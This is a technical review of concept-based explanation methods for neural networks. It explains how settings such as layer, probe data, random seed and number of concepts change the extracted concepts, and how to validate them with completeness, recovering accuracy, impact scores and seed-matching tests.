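# How settings change concept-based explanations of neural networks, and how to validate them

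## How concept explainers work and what the user must set

A concept-based explanation describes a trained neural network's predictions in terms of a few features, called concepts, that a person can recognise, such as striped fur in a photograph or scorn in a film review. A concept explainer is a method that produces such explanations by extracting concepts from the network's internal computations, without changing the network. Researchers developed concept explainers partly because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps, which colour the pixels that most affect a prediction. A heatmap shows where the evidence is in a picture, but the user has to guess what the evidence is.

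Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied an explainer to the image classifier Inception-V3 and found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images of the class that they checked. To get this result, they first had to choose which layer of the network to examine, how finely to cut up each image, and how many groups to sort the pieces into (they chose 25). These values, which the user chooses before the explainer runs, are its settings, or hyperparameters. With other settings, the same network can yield other concepts, or the same concepts in a different order of importance.

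### From activations to named concepts

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, and each position in the list is called a unit, or neuron. Image networks produce a separate list for each region of the picture. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the fifth convolutional stage turns one photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 lists, each containing 512 numbers that describe a patch of the image.

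Such a list can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. In the late layers of large image classifiers, patches that look alike to people tend to lie close together in this space. A direction in the space gives each unit a fixed weight, which may be negative. If patches of grass lie far along some direction and other patches do not, that direction can represent grass. The inner product of a patch's activations with the direction (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) then measures how grassy the patch is.

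Single units of a network can be meaningful. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored how well individual units of image networks line up with labelled visual concepts, and tested whether random mixtures of units would do as well. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concluded that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. Later work has still mostly moved to directions. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies for the view that neurons are not interpretable in themselves, and describes combinations of neurons as the most common choice. A search over directions still includes single units, because each unit is itself a direction, but it has far more candidates than anyone could inspect, so the search settings matter a great deal.

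An explainer first splits the network f in two at a chosen layer, so that f = ψ∘φ. The lower part φ turns an input x into activations φ(x), and the upper part ψ turns those activations into a probability for each class. The explainer then extracts m concepts from the activations of many sample inputs. Finally, it scores inputs on each concept and estimates how much each concept contributes to the predictions.

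The explainer outputs a set of unnamed directions. To name them, a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that score highest on each one. Poché and colleagues list word clouds, highlighted example texts and labels written by a language model among the options. They tried a simple one, the five words that most strongly activate the concept. Names are not fully reproducible. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each concept in one word, on average a little over half of them gave the most frequent word or a synonym.

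### The families of explainer

Explainers differ mainly in how they find the directions. In the oldest approach, the user chooses the concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear classifier finds the direction that separates their activations from those of other images. This direction is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the class score rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. Network Dissection also needs labels, because it names existing units by comparing them with a large collection of annotated images.

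The other families need no concept labels. ACE (Ghorbani et al.) cuts the images of one class into segments and passes each segment through the network. It then clusters the resulting activations with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres. ACE treats each cluster it keeps as a concept and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

Matrix factorisation gives each patch an amount of every concept instead of assigning it to a single cluster. ICE, introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), stacks activations into a large table and approximates it by the product of two much smaller ones. One holds the concept directions, and the other holds the amount of each concept in each patch. No entry may be negative, so every patch is a sum of concepts. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues,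 2022) factorises the activations of image crops in the same way. It measures importance by varying the amounts at random and recording how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. It can also split a muddled concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer.

A third group learns the concept vectors by gradient descent, with the predictions as the target. One example is ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019). HI-Concept, from *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), also belongs to this group and adds a training term that rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction. Sparse autoencoders, a popular choice in recent work on language models, are small networks trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features,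 only a few of which are active at once.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these unsupervised methods as an encoder that turns activations into concept scores and a decoder that turns the scores back into activations. Clustering gives a patch a score of one for its own cluster and zero for all the others, while factorisation allows any non-negative scores. TCAV and Network Dissection have no decoder, so a user cannot feed their concepts back through the network to find out how much of a prediction the concepts account for.

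A good decoder does not make the concepts easy to understand, though. Zhang and colleagues compared factorisation and clustering with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data in a few directions. PCA reproduced the networks' predictions best, but its concepts were the hardest for people to recognise on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. When people matched a highlighted image region to one of five concepts, they were right 37.8% of the time with PCA, 66.3% with clustering and 74.4% with factorisation. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference between clustering and factorisation was not statistically significant.

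### ConceptSHAP step by step

ConceptSHAP is a good running example because all its settings appear in its formulas. In one test, Yeh and colleagues used a text classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. They treated each run of ten consecutive words as one part of the review and asked for m = 4 concepts.

For each part, the explainer takes the inner product of its activations with every concept vector. The vectors and the activations all have length 1, so the result lies between −1 and 1. Any value below a threshold β becomes zero, on the reasoning that a low value means only that the part is not close to the concept. The explainer then rescales the remaining values so that their squares add up to 1. For example, if three concepts have inner products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, then with β = 0.2 the second becomes zero, and rescaling gives concept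 scores of 0.6, 0 and 0.8. With β = 0.35 the first also becomes zero, and the third score rises to 1, although the input and the third concept are unchanged.

The explanation retains only the concatenated concept scores of all the parts of the input. A mapping g turns these scores back into activations, and the network's own upper part ψ turns the activations into a prediction. Together, g and ψ form the surrogate, which stands in for the original network. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, g is a small network with 500 hidden units. They kept ψ instead of training a new classifier on the scores so that the test would reflect the architecture and weights of the network being explained, and because training g alone takes much less computation.

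If the concepts capture what the network relies on, the surrogate should predict nearly as well as the network. Completeness puts this on a scale:

completeness = (accuracy of the surrogate − accuracy of chance) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of chance)

Both accuracies measure how often predictions match the true labels on held-out data. The formal definition uses the best possible g, but in practice one has to train g, so a low score can mean poor concepts or a poorly trained mapping.

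If a classifier sorts news articles into four equally common topics, guessing gets 25 of 100 articles right. If the network gets 90 right and the surrogate 77, completeness is (77 − 25) / (90 − 25) = 52/65 = 0.80. For the film reviews, Yeh and colleagues report a completeness of 0.97. With a network accuracy of 0.9 and chance at 0.5, the surrogate must have been right on about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89 of the reviews, so reducing each review to scores on four concepts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

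Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it can be a poor guide to the individual concepts in it. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of m independent yes-or-no features are present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the output, so a set of m − 1 correct concepts has a completeness of 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

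ConceptSHAP divides the credit among concepts using the Shapley value from game theory. A concept's importance is the average rise in completeness from adding it, across every order in which the concepts can be added one at a time. With two features in the odd-number example, whichever comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets 0.5. Yeh and colleagues argue that the TCAV score can miss such concepts because it measures the effect of a small step in a single direction.

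For the film reviews, the four concepts had Shapley values of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. By definition these should add up to the completeness of 0.97, but their sum is 0.90. Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression, which may explain the gap. The ranking also depends on how one measures importance. The first concept covers blunt condemnation ("worst", "awful") and the second covers milder negative remarks. When Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of the first concept to every test review, the average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364, even though the second concept has the higher Shapley value. They suggest that the second concept catches weakly negative reviews that the first misses.

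Completeness on its own would accept concept vectors that no actual patch or phrase resembles, as long as g could make use of them. The training objective therefore adds a second term, the regulariser:

R = λ₁ × (average inner product of each concept with its K nearest parts) − λ₂ × (average inner product between different concepts)

Training adjusts the concept vectors and g together to maximise the log-probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label, plus R. The first term of R pulls each concept towards the K training parts closest to it, where K is the neighbourhood size, so that the concept's top examples resemble one another. The second term pushes the concepts apart. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much completeness the user trades for these two properties.

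The push does not always prevent near-duplicate concepts. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues asked for 70 concepts and set both weights to 10, a hundred times the value they used for text. They still had to delete near-duplicates, which left 53 concepts.

### Measuring whether the explanation fits the network

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the original network computes. Completeness measures it only indirectly, because it compares the surrogate with the true labels. Zhao and colleagues instead use recovering accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the same prediction as the network, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used essentially the same measure and called it fidelity.

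Recovering accuracy can vary a good deal while completeness stays the same. In the news example, the network was right on 90 articles and the surrogate on 77. If the surrogate's correct answers all fall among the network's 90, and the surrogate also repeats the network's ten mistakes, their predictions match on 87 articles. If the surrogate is right on all ten articles that the network got wrong, they match on only 67. Completeness is 0.80 in both cases. Recovering accuracy is the more useful measure for explaining the network's errors, since a surrogate that corrects those errors cannot explain them.

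A stricter requirement is that the decoder rebuild the activations themselves. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the surrogate's outputs is at most the error in the rebuilt activations times a constant, which measures how strongly the upper part ψ can amplify a change. Accurate rebuilding therefore guarantees accurate predictions, at least where that constant is modest, but accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate rebuilding. On a ResNet-50, the actual output error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the rebuilding error lay in directions that hardly affect the rest of the network. A user who chooses settings by reconstruction error alone may therefore preserve detail that does not affect the predictions.

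None of these measures shows whether a particular concept matters. Zhao and colleagues measure a concept's impact by setting its score to zero and averaging, over the test inputs, how much the surrogate's predicted probabilities change. They tested BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. Ten directions from PCA had a recovering accuracy of 99.79% and an average impact of 0.001, while ten concepts from HI-Concept had a recovering accuracy of 99.90% and an average impact of 0.058. A surrogate can therefore match almost all of the network's predictions even when removing any one of its concepts barely changes the output.

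A concept may have a low impact because the network does not use the feature, or because the other concepts carry the same information and g can do without it. Impact is also measured on the surrogate, so it is only as reliable as the surrogate. When Zhao and colleagues applied ConceptSHAP to another language model, T5, on the same news articles, the surrogate matched none of the model's predictions. The average impact of 0.000 in that run is a result of the failed fit and is not evidence about T5.

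### The settings and their usual values

Most published defaults are values that worked in their authors' experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and clustering algorithms and kept what they judged best. Zhao and colleagues ran a grid search, systematically trying combinations of values. As a rule of thumb, Yeh and colleagues suggest choosing larger values for λ₁ and λ₂ as long as completeness stays high, usually above 0.95.

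The name of a method does not fix its settings either, so two people who both report "ACE concepts" for the same class may have used different layers and numbers of clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, keeps the original 50 images per class and three levels of segmentation, but by default it uses a different layer and forms 10 clusters where Ghorbani and colleagues formed 25.

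| Setting | What it controls | Usual default |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Where the network is cut. Later layers give more abstract concepts that cover more of the input | The last layers before the output (Zhang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Poché and colleagues); "mixed_8" of Inception-V3 in ACE |
| Example data | Which inputs, and which parts of them, the concepts come from | 50 images per class, each cut into 15, 50 and 80 segments (Ghorbani and colleagues); crops of images that the network assigns to the class (Fel and colleagues) |
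| Number of concepts, m | How many concepts the explainer must return | 10 (Zhao and colleagues, and the human study of Zhang and colleagues); 25 clusters before filtering in ACE; 4, 5 or 70 in ConceptSHAP |
| Threshold, β | The inner product below which a concept counts as absent | 0, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the dataset (Yeh and colleagues); 1/m (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Neighbourhood size, K | How many of the closest examples shape each concept during fitting | Half the average class size (Yeh and colleagues); a quarter of a batch of 128 (Zhao and colleagues) |
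| Regulariser weights, λ₁ and λ₂ | How strongly concepts are pulled towards their examples and pushed apart | Both 0.1, or both 10 for the animal images (Yeh and colleagues); 0.1 and 0.5 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Mapping g | How flexibly concept scores can be turned back into activations | Two-layer network with 500 hidden units (Yeh and colleagues) |
| Width and sparsity (sparse autoencoders) | How many features the dictionary holds, and how many are active at once | Chosen for each network; 5, 25 and 50 features in the small test by Kůr and colleagues |
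| Display cut-offs | Which regions or concepts the user gets to see | Heatmap values above 0.5 (Zhang and colleagues); normalised importance above 0.05 (Poché and colleagues) |

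## Choosing the layer and the example data, and measuring random variation

The user chooses the layer and the example data before the explainer extracts any concepts, and both choices limit what it can find. Most explainers also start from random numbers or draw some of their examples at random, so running one again with identical settings can give different concepts. A user who changes a setting needs to know how much of the resulting difference is due to chance.

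### The layer

Zhao and colleagues applied HI-Concept to layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the BERT model that sorts AG-News articles into four topics, asking for ten concepts each time. The average impact of a concept was about 0.150 at the three intermediate layers and about 0.058 at layer 12. It was highest at layer 6. The surrogate matched nearly all of BERT's predictions at every layer, so recovering accuracy doesn't help in choosing a layer here.

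The concepts at layer 12 were easier to read, and most corresponded to one topic, such as sports or technology. At layer 9, one concept mixed "government", "internet", "bomb" and "baseball", and another consisted mostly of adjectives such as "low" and "big". Coherence scores, which measure how well a concept's top words go together, also tended to rise with depth. Zhao and colleagues recommend layer 12 for debugging.

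The difference in impact is harder to interpret, because the comparison changes both the layer and what the explainer scores. At layers 3, 6 and 9 the explainer scores every token (a word or part of a word) on every concept. At layer 12 it scores only the activations of a marker that BERT places at the start of the input and uses for classification. An average article is 43 words long, so ten concepts give roughly 430 scores at an intermediate layer and only ten at layer 12. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher impact to the finer control that token-level concepts allow. A cleaner test would use a network that averages over all tokens before classifying, since the concepts could then be token-level at every depth. All their runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the impact varies by chance.

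Even when two layers yield a concept with the same name, it may not be the same concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, define what it would take for two concept vectors to be equivalent. Let a₁ be the activations at the earlier layer and f the part of the network between the two layers. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

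In words, adding v₁ at the earlier layer has the same result as adding v₂ at the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly each time the activations move by v₁. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition. For example, suppose a single unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 if the input was 2 but doesn't change the output if the input was −2, so no fixed v₂ can reproduce both results.

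TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other across layers. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the linear classifiers used to derive the shape vectors were more than 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scores from a late layer suggested that stripes positively influence both "tiger" and "leopard" (an animal with spots), while scores from earlier layers suggested that neither class was sensitive to stripes.

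To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues gave each concept-class pair a consistency score. The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the concept's influence, 0.5 if one layer in four disagrees, and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for the synthetic images and 0.868 for ImageNet, but 23% of the synthetic-image scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower. Most conclusions would therefore hold at a different layer, but a user who has tested only one layer can't tell which ones. The researchers recommend computing concept vectors at several layers.

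### The example data

TCAV and Network Dissection rely on labelled images, often called a probe dataset, which are usually not the network's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the network and the methods fixed and changed the probe dataset from ADE20k (19,733 images) to Pascal (10,103 images). The network was a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene.

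Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A simple regression from labelled concepts to the network's predictions also changed with the dataset. It explained the scene "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal.

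For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concept vectors learned from ADE20k and Pascal by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two datasets' vectors was 0.078, so they were almost perpendicular. Both sets of vectors still classified images well, with an image containing the concept scoring higher than one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

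Those results are compatible because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups of images. For the same reason, two random samples from ADE20k might also give rather different vectors, so changing the dataset may not explain the whole difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images contributes to it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They advise using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

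In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) measured how much the same swap changes the importance of concepts. They used 50 scenes and 730 candidate concepts, and scored each concept's importance from 0 to 1 as its rank divided by the number of concepts. Switching datasets changed TCAV's importance values by 0.41 on average, and those of two newer methods by 0.32 and 0.33. The values from a regression that used human labels for every concept also changed by 0.41, so errors in recognising the concepts can't be the only cause.

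Their own method, U-ACE, estimates each concept score with a margin of error. The margin is wide if the network's activations carry little information about the concept, or if the concept is unclear in the image. U-ACE then fits a linear regression from concept scores to class scores, with a prior that keeps the weights of uncertain concepts close to zero. If a concept's average error doubles, the prior variance of its weight falls to a quarter. The regression gives a mean and a variance for each weight, and Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by the mean divided by the standard deviation.

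With U-ACE, the swap changed importance by only 0.19. Some of this stability involves a trade-off, because the method gives almost no importance to concepts that are rare or missing in the probe dataset, whether or not the network uses them. Low importance under U-ACE can therefore mean that there was not enough evidence. Piratla and colleagues also tried estimating the margins by refitting the concept vectors many times, and found that this measured the uncertainty poorly. Repeated runs show the randomness of the fitting procedure, but they can't supply information missing from the example data.

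### Random examples in TCAV

In TCAV, a classifier learns to separate examples of a concept from negative examples, which the user normally draws at random. The resulting concept vector therefore varies from draw to draw. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) define the vector's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws. They prove that when the classifier is a logistic regression, under mild conditions and for large N, this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

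Their experiments on images, census records and film reviews broadly agree, but the result applies only to large N. On images with a ResNet-50, the variance rose at first and began to fall only at about 200 random examples.

The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, stayed roughly level as N grew. Each image counts towards the score only as a yes or a no, and Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the persistent variance to images that lie almost exactly on the border, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the answer. Averaging the scores from s independent runs should reduce the variance to 1/s of that of a single run, and their tests support this. If a user has 2,000 random examples, averaging ten runs of 200 should give a score with about a tenth of the variance of one run of 2,000. Fewer, larger runs are better for someone who needs the vector itself, for instance to edit the network's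 behaviour.

The kind of negative example also matters. In a test on skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues first used random images as negatives, and the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Drawing more random images would not have settled which contrast the user wants the vector to express.

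### Matching concepts between two runs

Explainers that find their own concepts pose an additional problem. They return concepts in an arbitrary order, so the third concept of one run may correspond to the first of the next, or to none. The user has to pair them up before comparing anything. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, sets out the usual procedure:

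1. Compute the cosine similarity between every concept of run A and every concept of run B.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine.
3. Report the share of pairs above a cut-off, commonly 0.7.

Suppose that two runs with m = 3 give these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Of the six possible pairings, A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 has the highest total, 0.82 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.07. Starting instead with the highest single cosine, A1–B1, leaves A2–B3 and A3–B2 as the best remaining pairs, for a total of 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.72 = 1.82. In the best pairing, two of the three pairs exceed 0.7, so the agreement is 67%. It is also 67% at a cut-off of 0.8, but 0% at 0.9. *PhysSAE* reports all three cut-offs, which is good practice because the agreement can change so much with the cut-off.

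Ten concepts give 3,628,800 possible pairings, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. For methods such as PCA, where a direction and its opposite are equivalent, the user should take absolute values of the cosines before pairing the concepts.

A simpler measure matches each concept in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B. In the example, A1 and A2 would both be matched to B1 and A3 to B2, so agreement would be 100% even though nothing matches B3. For large dictionaries, the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching hardly matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods select almost the same features. One-to-one matching is safer when there are only a few concepts and some are near-duplicates.

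Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a stricter test because each feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a feature as shared only if both directions match it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that pass this test alongside the nearest-neighbour share and the average highest cosine. These measures can differ widely, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

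### How much a new seed changes

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the starting values of an SAE's weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the seed. Under the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Much larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

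A clear name does not show that another run would find the same concept. For example, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only about 0.1.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if its nearest neighbour in the other run had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%. The type of SAE, its width and its sparsity also affect these percentages.

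Together, the unstable features span much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. The runs seem to divide that region along different axes. The unstable features also matter less to the network's output than the stable ones. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A user can therefore be more confident in an SAE's overall reconstruction than in the identity of any one feature, especially one found in a single run.

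Features with similar directions may do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image network, separately removed the feature that matched it in another seed's SAE, and compared how each removal changed the network's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Across three combinations of network, layer and SAE width, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed, compared with none after Li shuffled the matches.

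The lowest share came from layer 6 of the network DINOv2. Of the 512 pairs in that layer whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, 208 still failed. With SAEs of the same width, 41% of all matched pairs passed at layer 11, compared with 12% at layer 6. The choice of layer can therefore also affect how reproducible the concepts are, although the layer-6 SAEs had more features active at once, which may explain part of the gap.

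The amount of example data has a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the full-data result, but only 2% of features strictly matched those of the full-data SAE. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. The match shouldn't be expected to approach 100%, since full-data SAEs trained with different seeds would also disagree. Still, good reconstruction is a poor sign that the user has supplied enough data to identify individual concepts reliably.

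### Telling a setting's effect from chance

Agreement between seeds is the baseline for every other comparison. A setting affects the concepts only if changing it alters them more than changing the seed does. If two seeds share 42% of their features, 40% agreement between two values of a threshold is almost no evidence that the threshold affects them.

Applying the rule requires running the explainer with several seeds at each value of the setting. Four seeds at each of two values give six pairs of runs within each value and sixteen pairs across them. If agreement averages 70% within both values and 69% across them, there is no sign of an effect. If it averages 70% within both but only 40% across them, the setting has probably changed the concepts. If it averages 70% within one value and 45% within the other, the setting affects how reproducible the concepts are.

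A permutation test can show whether the gap between within-group and across-group agreement could be due to chance. Eight runs, four for each of two values of a setting, can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the setting had no effect, the true division would give the largest gap with a probability of 1 in 35, or about 3%. With three runs per value there are only ten divisions, so even the clearest result would occur by chance 10% of the time. Meeting the conventional 5% standard therefore requires at least four runs per value, each with a different seed.

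Some comparisons need a baseline that varies the sample of examples instead of the seed. Exact PCA needs one because it gives the same directions whatever the seed. A comparison of datasets also needs one, to check whether the results for Pascal and ADE20k differ by more than the results for two samples of ADE20k.

To compare concepts between layers, the user can run the same held-out inputs through both explainers and match concepts by how similar their scores are across those inputs. Cosines between concept vectors don't work here because the two layers' activations lie in different spaces. If one layer has token-level concepts and the other has a single score per text, the user first needs to combine each text's token scores, for example by taking the highest.

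## Choosing the number of concepts

Most explainers return exactly the number of concepts, m, that the user asks for, whether or not the activations contain that many distinct features. If m is too small, the explainer has to merge features that the network treats differently. If m is too large, it may split one feature into several, return the same feature twice, or return directions that have no clear meaning.

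### An example with three true features

Suppose a network correctly classifies 300 patches of landscape photographs, 100 each of meadow, wood and lake, by recognising grass, foliage and water. At the chosen layer, each patch's activation is a pair of numbers. The 50 sunlit grass patches lie at (0, 1) and the 50 shaded ones at (0, −1). The foliage patches are split evenly between (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5), and the water patches between (12, 0.5) and (12, −0.5).

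The explainer uses k-means, which places m centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the patches to their nearest centres. The surrogate represents each patch only by its cluster.

| m | Clusters | Sum of squared distances | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grass with foliage; water | 950 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Grass; foliage; water | 150 | 1 |
| 4 | Sunlit grass; shaded grass; foliage; water | 50 | 1 |

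With m = 2, grass and foliage share a cluster because they lie closest together. The surrogate classifies every lake patch correctly but can't tell meadow from wood, so it gets 200 of the 300 patches right. Chance is one third, so completeness is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. With m = 4, grass splits into two clusters because its patches are the most spread out. Completeness stays at 1 because the surrogate can assign both grass clusters to the same class. Completeness can therefore reveal a merger that affects the predictions, but it does not drop when a concept is split.

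Whether a split is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Sunlit and shaded grass produce different activations, and someone who suspects that the network fails in poor light may want to see them as separate concepts. But the distinction doesn't help explain why this network predicts "meadow".

In clustering, a surplus concept must take its examples from another concept. Methods that learn directions can also return near-duplicates, vectors that point almost the same way and respond to the same patches.

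A method can have any of these faults even when asked for the correct number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues made synthetic images containing up to 15 shapes, of which five determined the labels, and asked each method for m = 5 concepts. Eight people per method looked at the ten image parts closest to each concept and named the shape those parts had in common. They found all five relevant shapes among ConceptSHAP's concepts, but on average only 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. ACE returned the same shape more than once. One PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten of its examples, and one k-means concept was unrelated to the relevant shapes.

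### Why completeness may not rise smoothly

Choosing m by adding concepts until completeness stops rising can stop too early. For example, the odd-number network of Yeh and colleagues computes exclusive-or (XOR). With four features, completeness is 0 with one, two or three concepts and 1 with four.

A curve can also rise, go flat and rise again. For example, a network might have four equally common classes, determined by whether feature C is present and whether exactly one of features A and B is present. Knowing only C gives 50% accuracy, against 25% by chance, so completeness is (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33. Adding A without B does not help, so completeness is still 0.33 at m = 2. Adding B raises it to 1 at m = 3. A user who stopped at the first flat stretch would keep only one of the three concepts.

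Both examples assume that each concept is one of the individual features. An explainer that learns its concepts from scratch at each m can instead choose directions that mix features. In the odd-number network, a direction that weights all the features equally has an inner product with the activations that is proportional to the number of features present, and a flexible g could map that number to odd or even. A single mixed concept could then reach a completeness of 1, as long as the explainer does not rescale the score in a way that removes the count. High completeness at a very small m can therefore result from merging several features into one concept. The layer also matters, because a later layer may already have one direction that represents "odd".

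Yeh and colleagues deliberately built XOR into five of the 15 labels in their synthetic images, so their experiment doesn't show how common such relations are in networks trained on real data. Still, trying a few values of m beyond the first plateau takes little effort.

### What happened when researchers varied m

Zhao and colleagues ran HI-Concept with 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts on layer 12 of a BERT model that sorts AG-News articles into four topics. Average impact was highest with 5 concepts. The surrogate matched BERT's predictions more often with 10 concepts than with 5, and the explainer failed to learn with 50 or 100.

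They describe the effect of a large m on recovering accuracy rather differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they write that increasing the number of concepts raises recovering accuracy, but that performance declines when the number becomes too large. In the appendix, they report an improvement up to m = 10 and the failure at 50 and 100. The appendix is more specific, so it is safer to rely on. They tried nothing between 10 and 50, so it is unclear where the failure begins.

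It is also unclear whether m itself causes the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept the other settings at their defaults and used a single random seed. Yeh and colleagues fitted 70 concepts to their animal images with a completeness above 0.9, after making the regulariser much stronger. They used a different network and a different kind of data, but their result suggests that a large m may need its own training settings.

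HI-Concept's design may explain the peak at m = 5. Zhao and colleagues reserve one concept for context that the surrogate needs for accurate reconstruction, and they leave it out of the explanation. With m = 5, four concepts remain to explain the predictions, one for each topic. Average impact also tends to fall at larger m because the total effect is divided among more concepts.

The coherence scores in the same experiment fluctuated but mostly rose with m, even at the values where the explainer failed. Coherence alone is a poor basis for choosing m, because words can go together in ordinary text without helping the user understand the network.

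Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, tried 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts on seven text-classification datasets. Their method, ECO-Concept, learns the concepts as part of training the classifier rather than extracting them afterwards, and uses a language model during training to judge whether each concept makes sense. The number of concepts had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. Most measures were best at 20 concepts. Beyond 20, a smaller share of the concepts had a clear meaning, and a smaller share were distinct from one another.

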